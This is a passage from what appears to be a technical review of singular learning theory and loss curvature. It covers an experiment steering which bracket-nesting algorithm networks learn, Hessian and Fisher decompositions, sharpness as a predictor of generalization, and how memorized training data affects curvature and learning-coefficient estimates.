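Neither study of heads has a case where the right answer is known in advance. Wang and Murfet came closer with a task for which networks can learn either of two algorithms. The network reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested. Half of the 200,000 training strings are correctly nested, and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not correctly nested, never appear in training. A network can therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting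 (Nested) or by comparing the two counts (Equal-Count).

The excluded strings are an out-of-distribution test. Nested rejects them all, for an accuracy of 1, while Equal-Count accepts them all, for an accuracy of 0. No held-out probe from the training distribution can distinguish the two.

Wang and Murfet wanted to change which algorithm training produces by changing the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each solution, since Bayesian theory favors the solution with the lower LLC when the losses are equal. They used 30 networks that Li and colleagues had already trained, chosen for a good spread of test accuracies and for stable training and sampling. They then looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. To do this, they used the susceptibility, which is the derivative of a statistic such as the LLC with respect to the data distribution. Baker,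 Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Structural Inference*.

The strings with the highest susceptibility for Nested networks were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Among the strings that most affected Equal-Count networks, many had counts that differed by two and spent most of their length with more closing than opening brackets, as in "))()". Wang and Murfet built a modified training set around each type:

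- Almost Nested replaces 36,600 of the unequal strings with two copies each of 18,300 strings of the first type.
- Almost Equal removes 67,100 of the unequal strings and adds four copies each of 19,000 strings of the second type.

They estimated the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on all three datasets and then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Dataset | LLC estimates of Equal-Count networks | LLC estimates of Nested networks | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy after retraining |
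|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | almost unchanged | much higher | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | lower | far lower | 0.497 |

Almost Nested worked as designed. It raised the estimates of the Nested networks only, and all 100 retrained networks learned Equal-Count. Almost Equal should have raised the estimates of the Equal-Count networks, but it lowered the estimates of all the networks. The Nested estimates fell most, so the gap between the two solutions still moved in Nested's favor, and more of the retrained networks learned Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the derivative may have given the wrong prediction because it describes tiny changes in the data, while theirs were large. By their counts, almost-nested strings are about 0.5% of randomly generated strings and almost-equal ones about 3.7%. In the modified datasets, these types make up roughly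 37% and 70% of the strings that are not nested.

The slope could also explain the unexpected result. A network with a very low loss on the original data might still be uncertain about almost-equal strings, so it would no longer be at a minimum on a dataset dominated by them. At the nβ of 100 that Wang and Murfet used, an excess loss of 0.01 would lower the estimate by as much as 1. Comparing the loss and gradient of the 15 networks on the three datasets would test this explanation. However, a slope cannot explain the rise on Almost Nested.

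The density-ratio argument from singular learning theory also applies here. Both modified datasets keep every kind of string from the original and the correct answer for each string, so a network that reproduced the labels exactly would have the same true LLC on all three datasets. A network with finite weights never assigns a probability of exactly 1, so this condition holds only approximately, but the argument suggests that the estimates changed mainly because the curvature did. The Bayesian preference between the solutions can still change through terms that do not grow with n.

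On the original data, training also departs from the theory. If two solutions have equal loss, their posterior odds are about n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference between their learning coefficients. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1. The retrained networks instead split into two groups, with a mean accuracy of 0.310. Odds of 70 to 30 would need a Δλ of only about 0.07, ignoring terms that do not grow with n. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior is a hypothesis, and they count their results as evidence for it.

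The drop to 0.004 clearly shows that Almost Nested changed the outcome. The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 is weaker evidence. It is at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, but each set of 100 combines only 10 random seeds with 10 orderings of the data, so the real uncertainty is larger. The change in the LLC gap correctly predicted the direction in both cases. With only two modified datasets, that could be luck, and the strings might favor one algorithm for reasons unrelated to the coefficient. For instance, a network can reject "(())))" by count alone, whereas one that checks nesting must detect an error at the very end. Training on several other reweighted datasets, including some with no expected effect on the gap, would separate these explanations.

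### Larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the code experiment on a larger model. The closest test is by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They note that earlier estimates cover language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and a reward model with 9 billion, but only for whole models or components whose roles nobody had established independently. They used strings of nested brackets to probe all 154 checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, and compared the loss geometry of its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) with the effects of removing them.

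Their loss is the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions to those of the perturbed model. The checkpoint is therefore an exact minimum on any probe, so the loss has no slope there. The loss also doesn't depend on the correct answers, so a component that steers the model towards a wrong bracket gets as high a value as one that steers it towards the right bracket. This matters for Pythia, whose final accuracy on closing brackets was 0.595 with four bracket types.

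Ji and colleagues found that changes in the trace of the Fisher matrix between neighbouring checkpoints tracked changes in the effect of removing a component, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is weak evidence about which component specializes. At high inverse temperature, the learning coefficient estimate approximates a count of the constrained directions. This count was more specific to individual components, but it did not follow the further growth of a component already in the bracket circuit. Wang and colleagues' settings bring the estimate closer to the trace, because with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with curvature well below 7 contributes nearly in proportion to its curvature.

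Ji and colleagues also question the sampler. They report that at this scale, standard localization lets the sampler move each weight by several times the weight's size, which changes the model's predictions. If the localization is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the localization. They therefore sampled only from a region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

Susceptibilities have some support at a similar scale. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-weight Pythia model, and the groups remained coherent when measured in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This suggests that models of different sizes respond to similar patterns in the data, but it does not test whether a higher coefficient on code identifies a head that specializes in code.

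## Curvature on training, held-out and shifted data

At common sampler settings, the LLC estimate follows the curvature of the probe loss more closely than it follows the volume exponent. Changes to the probe that alter the Hessian therefore tend to alter the estimate. The Hessian depends on the probe's inputs and on how well the model fits the probe's labels, and the Gauss-Newton decomposition separates these two influences.

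### The Gauss-Newton term and the residual term

A classifier or language model computes a score for each possible output and converts the scores z into probabilities p. Applying the chain rule twice to the loss on one example gives

∇²ℓ = JᵀAJ + Σ_c r_c ∇²z_c.

For one example, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights is JᵀAJ + Σ_c r_c ∇²z_c, where z_c is the model's score for output c. J holds the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. A is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, which equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of the model's output probabilities. The residual r_c is the model's probability for output c, minus 1 if c is the correct output. JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton term, and the sum over c is the residual term. The Hessian on a probe set is the average of the Hessians of its examples.

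Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that A does not depend on the label. The Gauss-Newton term therefore depends only on the probe's inputs, and the labels enter only through the residuals.

With two possible outputs, the output curvature A reduces to p(1 − p), the factor that tends to make the loss flatter on predictable code. Training pushes the probability of the correct output towards 1 on the examples the model fits, so their Gauss-Newton curvature shrinks even if J stays the same. The model may be less confident on unseen examples. If p is 0.99 on a fitted example and 0.6 on an unseen one, the output curvature is 0.0099 on the fitted example and 0.24 on the unseen one, about 24 times higher.

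J also varies between inputs, and this variation can outweigh this effect. For example, a model with score z = abx and weights a = b = 2.14 gives p = 0.99 at x = 1. The squared length of J is x²(a² + b²), or 9.19, so the Gauss-Newton term has a trace of 0.091. At x = 0.088 the model gives p = 0.6, but the squared length of J is 128 times smaller, and the trace falls to 0.017.

The residual term depends on the labels. In this model, the only nonzero second derivative of z is the mixed one in a and b, which equals x. At x = 1, the residual term therefore adds r, the residual, to the curvature in the direction where a and b increase equally, and subtracts r in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. The table gives the Hessian at x = 1 for three probes that differ only in their labels.

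| Probe | Average residual | Trace | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label is always 1 | −0.01 | 0.091 | 0.081 and 0.010 |
| Held-out, label is 1 in 99% of cases | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 and 0 |
| Held-out, label is 1 in 90% of cases | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.181 and −0.090 |

The trace is the same on all three probes, but the largest eigenvalue more than doubles from the first row to the third. In the third row the model is overconfident, and the checkpoint has a direction of negative curvature that does not appear on the training probe.

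If the model gives the wrong output a small probability ε, the residual has size ε and the output curvature is ε(1 − ε). Both shrink at about the same rate, so a better fit does not make the residual term negligible compared with the Gauss-Newton term. On unseen data, the residuals for an input average to zero if the model's probabilities are right.

### Which labels the Fisher matrix uses

The Fisher matrix averages ggᵀ, and for a single example the gradient g equals Jᵀ(y − p), where y has a 1 for the label and zeros elsewhere. If the label comes from the model's own probabilities, the average of (y − p)(y − p)ᵀ is exactly A. With two outputs, for example,

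p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The Fisher matrix computed with labels drawn from the model is thus the Gauss-Newton term, and it depends only on the probe's inputs. In the two-weight model, its trace is 0.091 on all three probes.

Researchers sometimes use the dataset's true labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. The factor p(1 − p) then becomes the average of (y − p)², which depends on how well the model fits the labels. For the three probes in the table, the trace of the empirical Fisher matrix is 0.0009, 0.091 and 0.90. The training and overconfident held-out values differ by a factor of about a thousand, even though the weights and the input are identical. The two versions of the Fisher matrix agree only in the middle row, where the model's probabilities match the data.

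When the labels are drawn from the model, a prediction made with probability 0.99 gives the same small Fisher value whether it is right or wrong. A low value on shifted data may therefore mean only that the model is confidently wrong there.

In a language model, each token is the label at one position and part of the input at every later position. Only the labels are drawn from the model when computing the Fisher matrix, so a Fisher matrix for code still depends on the code that the model reads. Ji and colleagues use the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as their loss, and the Hessian of this loss at the checkpoint is exactly this Fisher matrix.

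### Spectra measured on training and test images

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, compared the two kinds of probe directly. He estimated the spectrum (the distribution of eigenvalues) of the Hessian for an image classifier with 28 million weights trained on several standard datasets. He used a version of the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates the spectrum by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, so it never stores the full matrix.

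The training and test spectra had the same general shape. Most eigenvalues formed a continuous bulk near zero, and there were roughly as many large outliers as classes. The two spectra clearly differed in magnitude, even though Papyan had divided each Hessian by its number of examples.

He also split both Hessians into their Gauss-Newton and residual terms for a handwritten-digit classifier. The outliers came from the Gauss-Newton term on both training and test images. On training images, the bulk of that term was much smaller than the bulk of the full Hessian, and the residual term produced the upper tail of the bulk. On test images, the Gauss-Newton bulk was closer in size to the full one and produced the upper tail. This fits the formulas, since output curvature is low on images the network has learned to classify confidently. Papyan found that the residual term was never negligible and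 was sometimes the larger of the two, although an earlier study of small networks had suggested that it might be close to zero. A Fisher matrix with model-drawn labels therefore omits a substantial part of the Hessian, and the omission mattered more on his training images than on his test images.

The spectrum also depends on which classes are in the probe. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, subtracted parts of the matrices one at a time to find the source of each feature. The average gradient over all classes produces the largest outlier, and differences between the class averages produce the next group, which has one fewer outlier than there are classes. With the same weights, a shifted probe with images from only three of ten classes should therefore produce fewer outliers. The analysis assumes that all classes are equally common, which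 is not true in next-token prediction.

Papyan's training sets had about 50,000 images and his test sets about 10,000, and the number of examples used to compute the Hessian also affects its spectrum. The trace on a fresh sample is an unbiased estimate of the population trace. The largest eigenvalue is biased upward because it is a maximum over directions, which picks up sampling noise. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction for half of all inputs, and curvature 1 in a perpendicular direction for the other half. Both eigenvalues of the population Hessian are then 0.5. The expected largest eigenvalue is 0.62 on ten examples and 0.51 on a thousand, while the trace is always 1.

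*Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) reports this broadening in a network that sorts small images into 100 classes. Throughout training, the Hessian spectrum was much broader on a batch of 128 images than on the full data. But a moderate sample may be enough for the extreme eigenvalues. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) compared the ten largest and ten smallest eigenvalues on a fixed 2,500 training images (5% of the set) with those on the whole set, and found them close enough for its purposes. A comparison of training and held-out curvature should still use probes of equal size, so that sampling noise affects both alike.

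### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Individual memorized examples tend to have high curvature. If the model predicts a passage only because it has stored that passage, a small change in the relevant weights can sharply increase the loss. Because the output curvature is near zero for a confident prediction, the high curvature must come from a large J. At p = 0.99, J needs a squared length of about 10,000 to produce a curvature of 100.

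This sharpness is hard to see in an average over a large probe. Suppose a model has memorized a million examples, each through its own direction in weight space, with a curvature of 100 on that example and 0 on the others. All the examples also use one shared direction, with a curvature of 1 on each. In the Hessian averaged over all of them, each private direction has a curvature of 0.0001, while the shared direction still has 1. On a probe of 1,000 of these examples, each of their private directions has a curvature of 0.1, a thousand times more.

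Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this contrast to remove memorized text from language models without needing a list of the text to remove. They describe the private directions as largely cancelling in the average, but averaging dilutes them instead, because contributions to the Fisher matrix are never negative.

They measured the average curvature with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Fisher matrix for one weight matrix W at a time. Let a be the vector of activations that enters W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of W. The gradient with respect to W itself is gaᵀ, so the exact Fisher block is an average of products of ggᵀ and aaᵀ. K-FAC replaces this with a product of averages:

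F_W ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the exact block has 16 trillion entries, while the two factors together have 17 million. The approximation is good to the extent that activations and gradients vary independently.

Each direction in this approximation combines an eigenvector of the gradient matrix with an eigenvector of the activation matrix, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues computed both matrices on about 20 million tokens from the training mixture of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They sampled the labels from the model's predictions, so the matrices do not depend on whether the model predicts the text correctly. A held-out sample of the same mixture should therefore give nearly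 the same matrices as a training sample, unless the activations or the model's confidence differ on text it was trained on.

In the 22nd layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text.

### What removing the flat directions did

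Merullo and colleagues then edited two weight matrices in each of three layers. They kept just enough of the sharpest directions to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. The table shows the larger model's accuracy (%) before and after the edit.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages from the training corpus | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting memorized historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
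| Grade-school mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation but preserved most logical reasoning, with intermediate losses in arithmetic and factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Some reasoning tasks did get worse. Besides the drop in counting, accuracy at following navigation instructions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. Perplexity on held-out text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats per token.

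Curvature may not have been essential. Merullo and colleagues also tried cutting the smallest components in the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a layer's weight matrices, which requires no probe data. After this edit, the model still recited 3.0% of corpus passages and 17.5% of quotations, with a slightly lower perplexity of 22.5. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the model with 1 billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. The curvature method also needed some examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

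An experiment on images gave a cleaner test because the researchers controlled which examples the classifier had to memorize, by giving 10% of the training images random labels. Their edit cut the share of memorized random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The edited classifier gave the true label to 66.5% of the randomly labeled images, up from 10.5%, and its validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

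In a language model, a direction could be flat on average because few inputs use it, so flatness does not prove that the direction stores memorized text. An exact method for addition, for example, might also serve few inputs. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions could contain precise, sophisticated structure. Their test on factual relations fits the frequency explanation. The edit barely affected several of the most common relations, but accuracy fell by 78% on one of the rarest, which links companies to their chief executives.

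### Curvature with respect to the input

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images by removing noise step by step. They took second derivatives of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, not the model's weights. Their statistic is the sum of the squared entries of this Hessian, averaged over images.

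They trained models on between 128 and 10,240 images and counted how many generated images were near-copies of a training image. In a model trained on 128 faces, curvature on training images began to rise before any copies appeared and continued to rise as the share of copies grew. Curvature on held-out images followed the training curve until the share of copies began to grow faster. In models trained on photographs, held-out curvature reached a minimum and then rose once memorization was heavy, although held-out loss was still falling.

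Sule and colleagues find that training curvature rises with memorization, which seems to contradict Merullo and colleagues, who link memorization to flat directions. But the papers use different Hessians and average in different orders. Sule and colleagues square the entries for each image before averaging, so averaging does not dilute sharpness that lies in different directions for different images. If each of N examples has a curvature of h in its own direction, the average of the squared sizes is h², while the squared size of the average Hessian is only h²/N.

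They also proved a bound on the effect of a single training image x. Let M be the difference between the loss on x of a model trained with x and that of a model trained without it. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest other training image, and κ the curvature at x in the model that never saw x. Then

|M| ≤ C + (3/2)κd² + (2ρ/3)d³ + (a small number) · d,

where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes between images and C is a constant. The argument starts from the nearest neighbour, which the second model did see, so its loss and slope there are small. Moving a distance d to x can raise the loss only as far as the curvature allows. The curvature in the bound is therefore a held-out one.

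The bound is weak evidence by itself. In the paper's derivation, C can grow in proportion to the number of training images, so it could be larger than the curvature term. The proof also replaces the size of the Hessian with its square, which is guaranteed to be an upper bound only when that size is at least 1. Sule and colleagues call the result a plausibility argument.

Training a separate model without each image would have taken too much computation, so for models trained on 128 and 1,024 photographs, Sule and colleagues removed the ten most memorized images together and trained a second model on the rest. The difference in loss between the two models on these ten images fell sharply early in training, levelled off, then fell again as copying became widespread. The second model's curvature on the removed images roughly matched these phases. At the very end of training, though, the curvature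 rose while the loss difference kept falling, and they conclude that the two are no longer linked in the highly overfitted regime. One possible reason is that overfitting raises curvature on all unseen images, so the statistic is no longer specific to the removed ones.

It is uncertain how far the larger model had overfitted by then. According to the main text, every model except the one trained on 4,096 images reached 100% copies, but the appendix lists peaks of 85% for 512 images, 20% for 1,024 and 0.6% for 2,048. Curvature also did not predict how often a model copied a particular image. The proposed signal for stopping training, a peak in the gap between training and held-out curvature, appeared only when memorization was already high.

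### Sharpness as a predictor of performance elsewhere

Researchers have long hoped to predict a network's performance on new data from sharpness, some measure of curvature at the end of training. Papyan (2018) traces the idea to a 1997 conjecture by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, and cites a 2016 study in which large-batch training led to sharper minima and worse performance on new data.

Low training curvature can also result from overconfidence. Suppose a model's only weight sets the probability p of label 1 for every input. All ten training examples have label 1, but in new data 10% of the labels are 0. Further training raises p.

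| p | Training loss | Curvature, training or held-out | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.692 |

The training minimum becomes flatter as the held-out loss doubles. Curvature on held-out data does not reveal this increase either, because the Hessian of the loss has no residual term when the score is linear in the weights.

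Curvature also depends on how a network represents a function. In the two-weight model, doubling a and halving b leaves its predictions unchanged on every dataset, but the Gauss-Newton trace at x = 1 rises from 0.091 to 0.193. The LLC does not have this problem because a smooth change of coordinates preserves the volume exponent.

Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested measures that correct for such rescaling on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization, but it did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt generalization depending on the setup. In several cases the sharper models had lower error on out-of-distribution data, the opposite of the classical expectation.

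Other work looks at the shape of the spectrum instead of its size. Papyan (2020) proves that the ratio of outliers to bulk in the Fisher matrix predicts misclassification in multinomial logistic regression, a single-layer classifier. The ratio is unaffected by any common scaling of the spectrum, including the shrinkage caused by confidence. The theorem does not necessarily hold for deep networks. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, examined criteria that estimate generalization from the whole spectrum. These criteria assume that the spectrum behaves similarly across many networks, with mainly positive eigenvalues. The assumption held for many combinations of optimizer, dataset and preprocessing, but external manipulation of the gradients made the eigenvalues mainly negative, and the criteria no longer applied.

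Training curvature may contain no relevant information about a shifted probe. Suppose the straight-line model y = wx is fitted to outputs x² on inputs between 0 and 1. Its training curvature is 1/3, the average of x². If the true outputs continue to follow x² between 1 and 2, the excess loss there is 0.86. If they follow the fitted line 0.75x instead, it is zero. The training curvature is the same in both cases, and so is the curvature on the shifted inputs, which is 7/3, so distinguishing them requires the loss or its gradient on the shifted probe.

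## How memorized examples affect each statistic

A model can predict a training example well because it has learned a general pattern or because it has memorized that example. Memorized examples lower the loss on a training probe, and the sharp curvature of each one adds to the Hessian and the LLC estimate computed on that probe. A held-out probe that contains no copies of these examples shows neither effect.

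### Memorized text and extractable text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this definition into a measurement. They train many models on random subsets of a dataset and define the counterfactual memorization of an example x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of the models trained with x − average accuracy on x of the models trained without x,

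where accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. They trained 400 models with 112 million weights for 60 epochs, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300.

Each document serves as a training probe for some models and as a held-out probe for the others. Averaged over all documents, mem(x) equals the training accuracy minus the held-out accuracy. On a collection of news articles, the two accuracies were 47.6% and 31.1%, so the average score was about 0.165. Individual scores were as high as 0.65 for text in capital letters, tables and mixed languages, and about 0.04 for stock-market reports written from a template.

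Other researchers ask whether a model can reproduce a text. A common test gives the model 32 tokens and checks whether its most probable continuation matches the next 32 exactly. The test is strict, since a model that gets each token right with an independent probability of 0.9 passes only 3% of the time and needs 0.98 to pass half the time. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not confirm 10–20% of the Pythia sequences that earlier researchers had listed as extractable. They attribute this to small numerical differences between machines.

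A text can also be extractable without being counterfactually memorized. If a licence notice appears in thousands of documents, removing one of those documents changes nothing. Extraction becomes more common as the number of copies grows, but among the 38,000 or so news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and mem(x). The correlation is negative because models that lack a document often train on copies of it. When each model trains on a random quarter of the data, 76% of the models that lack a document with five other copies still train on at least one of them.

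### Copies in the training data and in held-out sets

In single-pass pretraining, the model reads each document once, so it trains on a text with 100 copies for the equivalent of 100 epochs. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how common duplication was in four datasets. They counted two documents as near-duplicates if changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other.

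| Dataset | Training examples that are near-duplicates | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 4.60% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 14.35% |
| LM1B (single news sentences) | 4.86% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 0.72% |

One 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times in the C4 training set and 61 times in the validation set, which is 0.02% of the examples in each. A random split distributes copies between the two sets in proportion to their sizes, so an ordinary held-out set estimates the loss on the corpus as collected, including repetitions, but not the loss on text the model has never seen.

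The difference is large enough to affect a loss curve. Lee and colleagues evaluated existing models on the official validation sets and then on the duplicated and unique examples separately. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

| Model and dataset | Official set | Duplicated examples | Unique examples | Reduction in loss from duplicates (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 | 0.08 |
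| GROVER-XL, RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 | 0.03 |

Models do better on duplicated text partly because they trained on copies of it, though such text may also be easier to predict. When Lee and colleagues trained new models on C4 with the near-duplicates removed, these models did about as well as the original on unique validation text and significantly worse on duplicated text. Zhang and colleagues found a validation article that was also in the training set under a different web address. Including the training copy raised accuracy on both copies by 38 percentage points.

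Repeated text can also change the loss on text that has no copies. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from repeating a small subset. When that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million weights performed no better than one about half its size. Both fewer and many more repetitions did less damage. The damage peaked when the loss on the repeated text approached zero. They suspect that storing the text used up much of the model's capacity.

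Repeated training data affects stage boundaries even on a clean held-out probe. With 90% repeated tokens, the held-out loss fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. With 50%, it had a long plateau, which a researcher looking for stages in the loss curve could mistake for the end of one. The average held-out loss also hides damage to particular abilities. With 3% repeated tokens, models copied a repeated paragraph only as well as models a third of their size, but their overall loss matched that of models about 15% smaller. The repetition also disproportionately damaged induction heads, so it could change the timing or size of the stage in which they form.

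### When models memorize

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, randomly assigning each text between 0 and 256 copies. The texts with no copies make a good held-out probe because they differ from the inserted texts only by chance.

For an 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower the loss on it detectably, but exact continuation showed no effect until there were 16 copies. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-weight model had not memorized them, but when they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on the same texts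 throughout.

A training probe's loss depends on how long ago the model was last trained on the text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) shows this for one sequence repeated every 40 steps during a small model's training. The loss on that sequence fell and rose in large cycles as the model learned and forgot it, even late in training.

Eichin and colleagues argue that much memorization happens very early in training. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, they compared losses on sequences that the final model could and could not reproduce, matching the two groups by whether a sequence had more than five copies. The losses separated by step 256 for sequences with more than five copies and by step 1,000 for the rest, both within the first 1% of training.

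Memorization probably does not explain that early separation for the rarer texts. If copies fall at random over the run's 143,000 steps, a text with five copies has about a 3% chance of appearing in the first 1,000. The model had not yet read most of these sequences, so their lower loss probably means they were easier to predict, and matching by number of copies does not control for difficulty.

Eichin and colleagues' result on forgetting does not have this problem. They simulated weight updates at each checkpoint and divided the change in a sequence's loss among the training texts in the batch. From step 256 onward, updates on other text tended to raise the loss on frequently copied sequences, but had an average effect close to zero on rarer ones. They infer that frequent copies keep restoring what other training overwrites, while the rarer memorized texts use weights that training on other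 text hardly changes.

### What a memorized subset adds to a training probe

A model's storage capacity limits how much memorization can lower the average training loss. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates this capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models, using models trained on random data, which contain no pattern to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for its small transformers trained on random labels.

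At the higher figure of 3.6 bits per weight, the 1-billion-weight Pythia model could store 3.6 billion bits, or 2.5 billion nats. It trained on about 300 billion tokens, so memorization could lower its average training loss by at most roughly 0.008 nats per token. Min's model, with 1.5 billion weights and one billion unique tokens, could store 3.7 nats per token, more than its entire held-out loss. This difference in capacity per token explains why the training and held-out loss curves nearly coincide in single-pass runs and separate widely after many epochs.

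The effect on the LLC depends on the sampler's settings. Take a probe of a million training examples, of which 1% are memorized. As in the earlier curvature example, each memorized example has its own direction in weight space, with a curvature of 0.0001 in the average loss. Together, the 10,000 directions add 1 to the trace of the Hessian and 5,000 to the LLC of the training loss. The formula for a quadratic loss gives what the estimator recovers:

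| nβ | γ | Added to the training estimate | Added to the held-out estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 22 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 72,000 | 100 | 340 | 0 |
| 72,000 | 1 | 4,400 | 0 |

At nβ = 22 and γ = 100, the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, memorized examples barely affect the estimates. Close agreement between training and held-out estimates at such settings is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized little.

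Memorization can also create stage boundaries. If the score's sensitivity to the weights stays fixed, an example's curvature falls about 25-fold as the probability p of the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.99. With nβ = 22 and γ = 1, memorized examples that add 11 to the estimate at p = 0.5 would add only 0.4 at p = 0.99.

If this takes 5,000 steps, while everything else the model learns raises the estimate by 1 every 1,000 steps, the training estimate falls by about 5.6 over the period and then starts rising again. The training curve is flat at the peak and at the trough, so a method that places boundaries where the LLC curve is flat would find two. It would find none on the held-out curve, which rises steadily.

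The loss on a probe set is an average over examples, so the LLC estimate is also an average of per-example values, each equal to nβ times that example's average rise in loss. *Interpreting Complexity*, a post on per-example estimates, computes these values for a small digit classifier trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. The mislabeled images, which the network had to memorize, had significantly higher values than the others. This supports the assumption that memorized examples are unusually sensitive.

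In a classifier trained only on correct labels, misshapen and ambiguous digits had the highest values. A high value therefore identifies an unusual example, which may or may not be memorized. The values did not correlate with the example's loss at the checkpoint, so they contain information that the loss does not.

### Modular addition

Modular addition lets researchers control how much a network must memorize. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a modulus p, so for p = 53 the answer to 50 + 10 is 7. There are p² possible questions. A network can store the answers one by one or learn the rule. If the answers come from a random table instead, there is no rule to learn, so the network can only store them.

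*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that the estimated LLC grows linearly with the modulus p in networks that have learned modular addition. Those estimates were within a factor of two of the theoretical prediction. For the largest modulus, they differed by about 10% across networks that had learned four to seven separate copies of the addition mechanism. In networks of the same design trained on random tables, the estimate grew roughly quadratically with p. Up to a modulus of 25, it matched the number of memorized pairs apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, where the networks no longer reached a loss near zero.

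Growth should be quadratic if each stored answer needs its own precisely set weights, because a random table in which the order of the two numbers does not matter has p(p + 1)/2 separate answers. That is 55 for p = 10 and 325 for p = 25.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive exact coefficients for a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. With K hidden units, the network has 3pK weights. Under their conditions, and when the network is not too wide, a typical exact solution has

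λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

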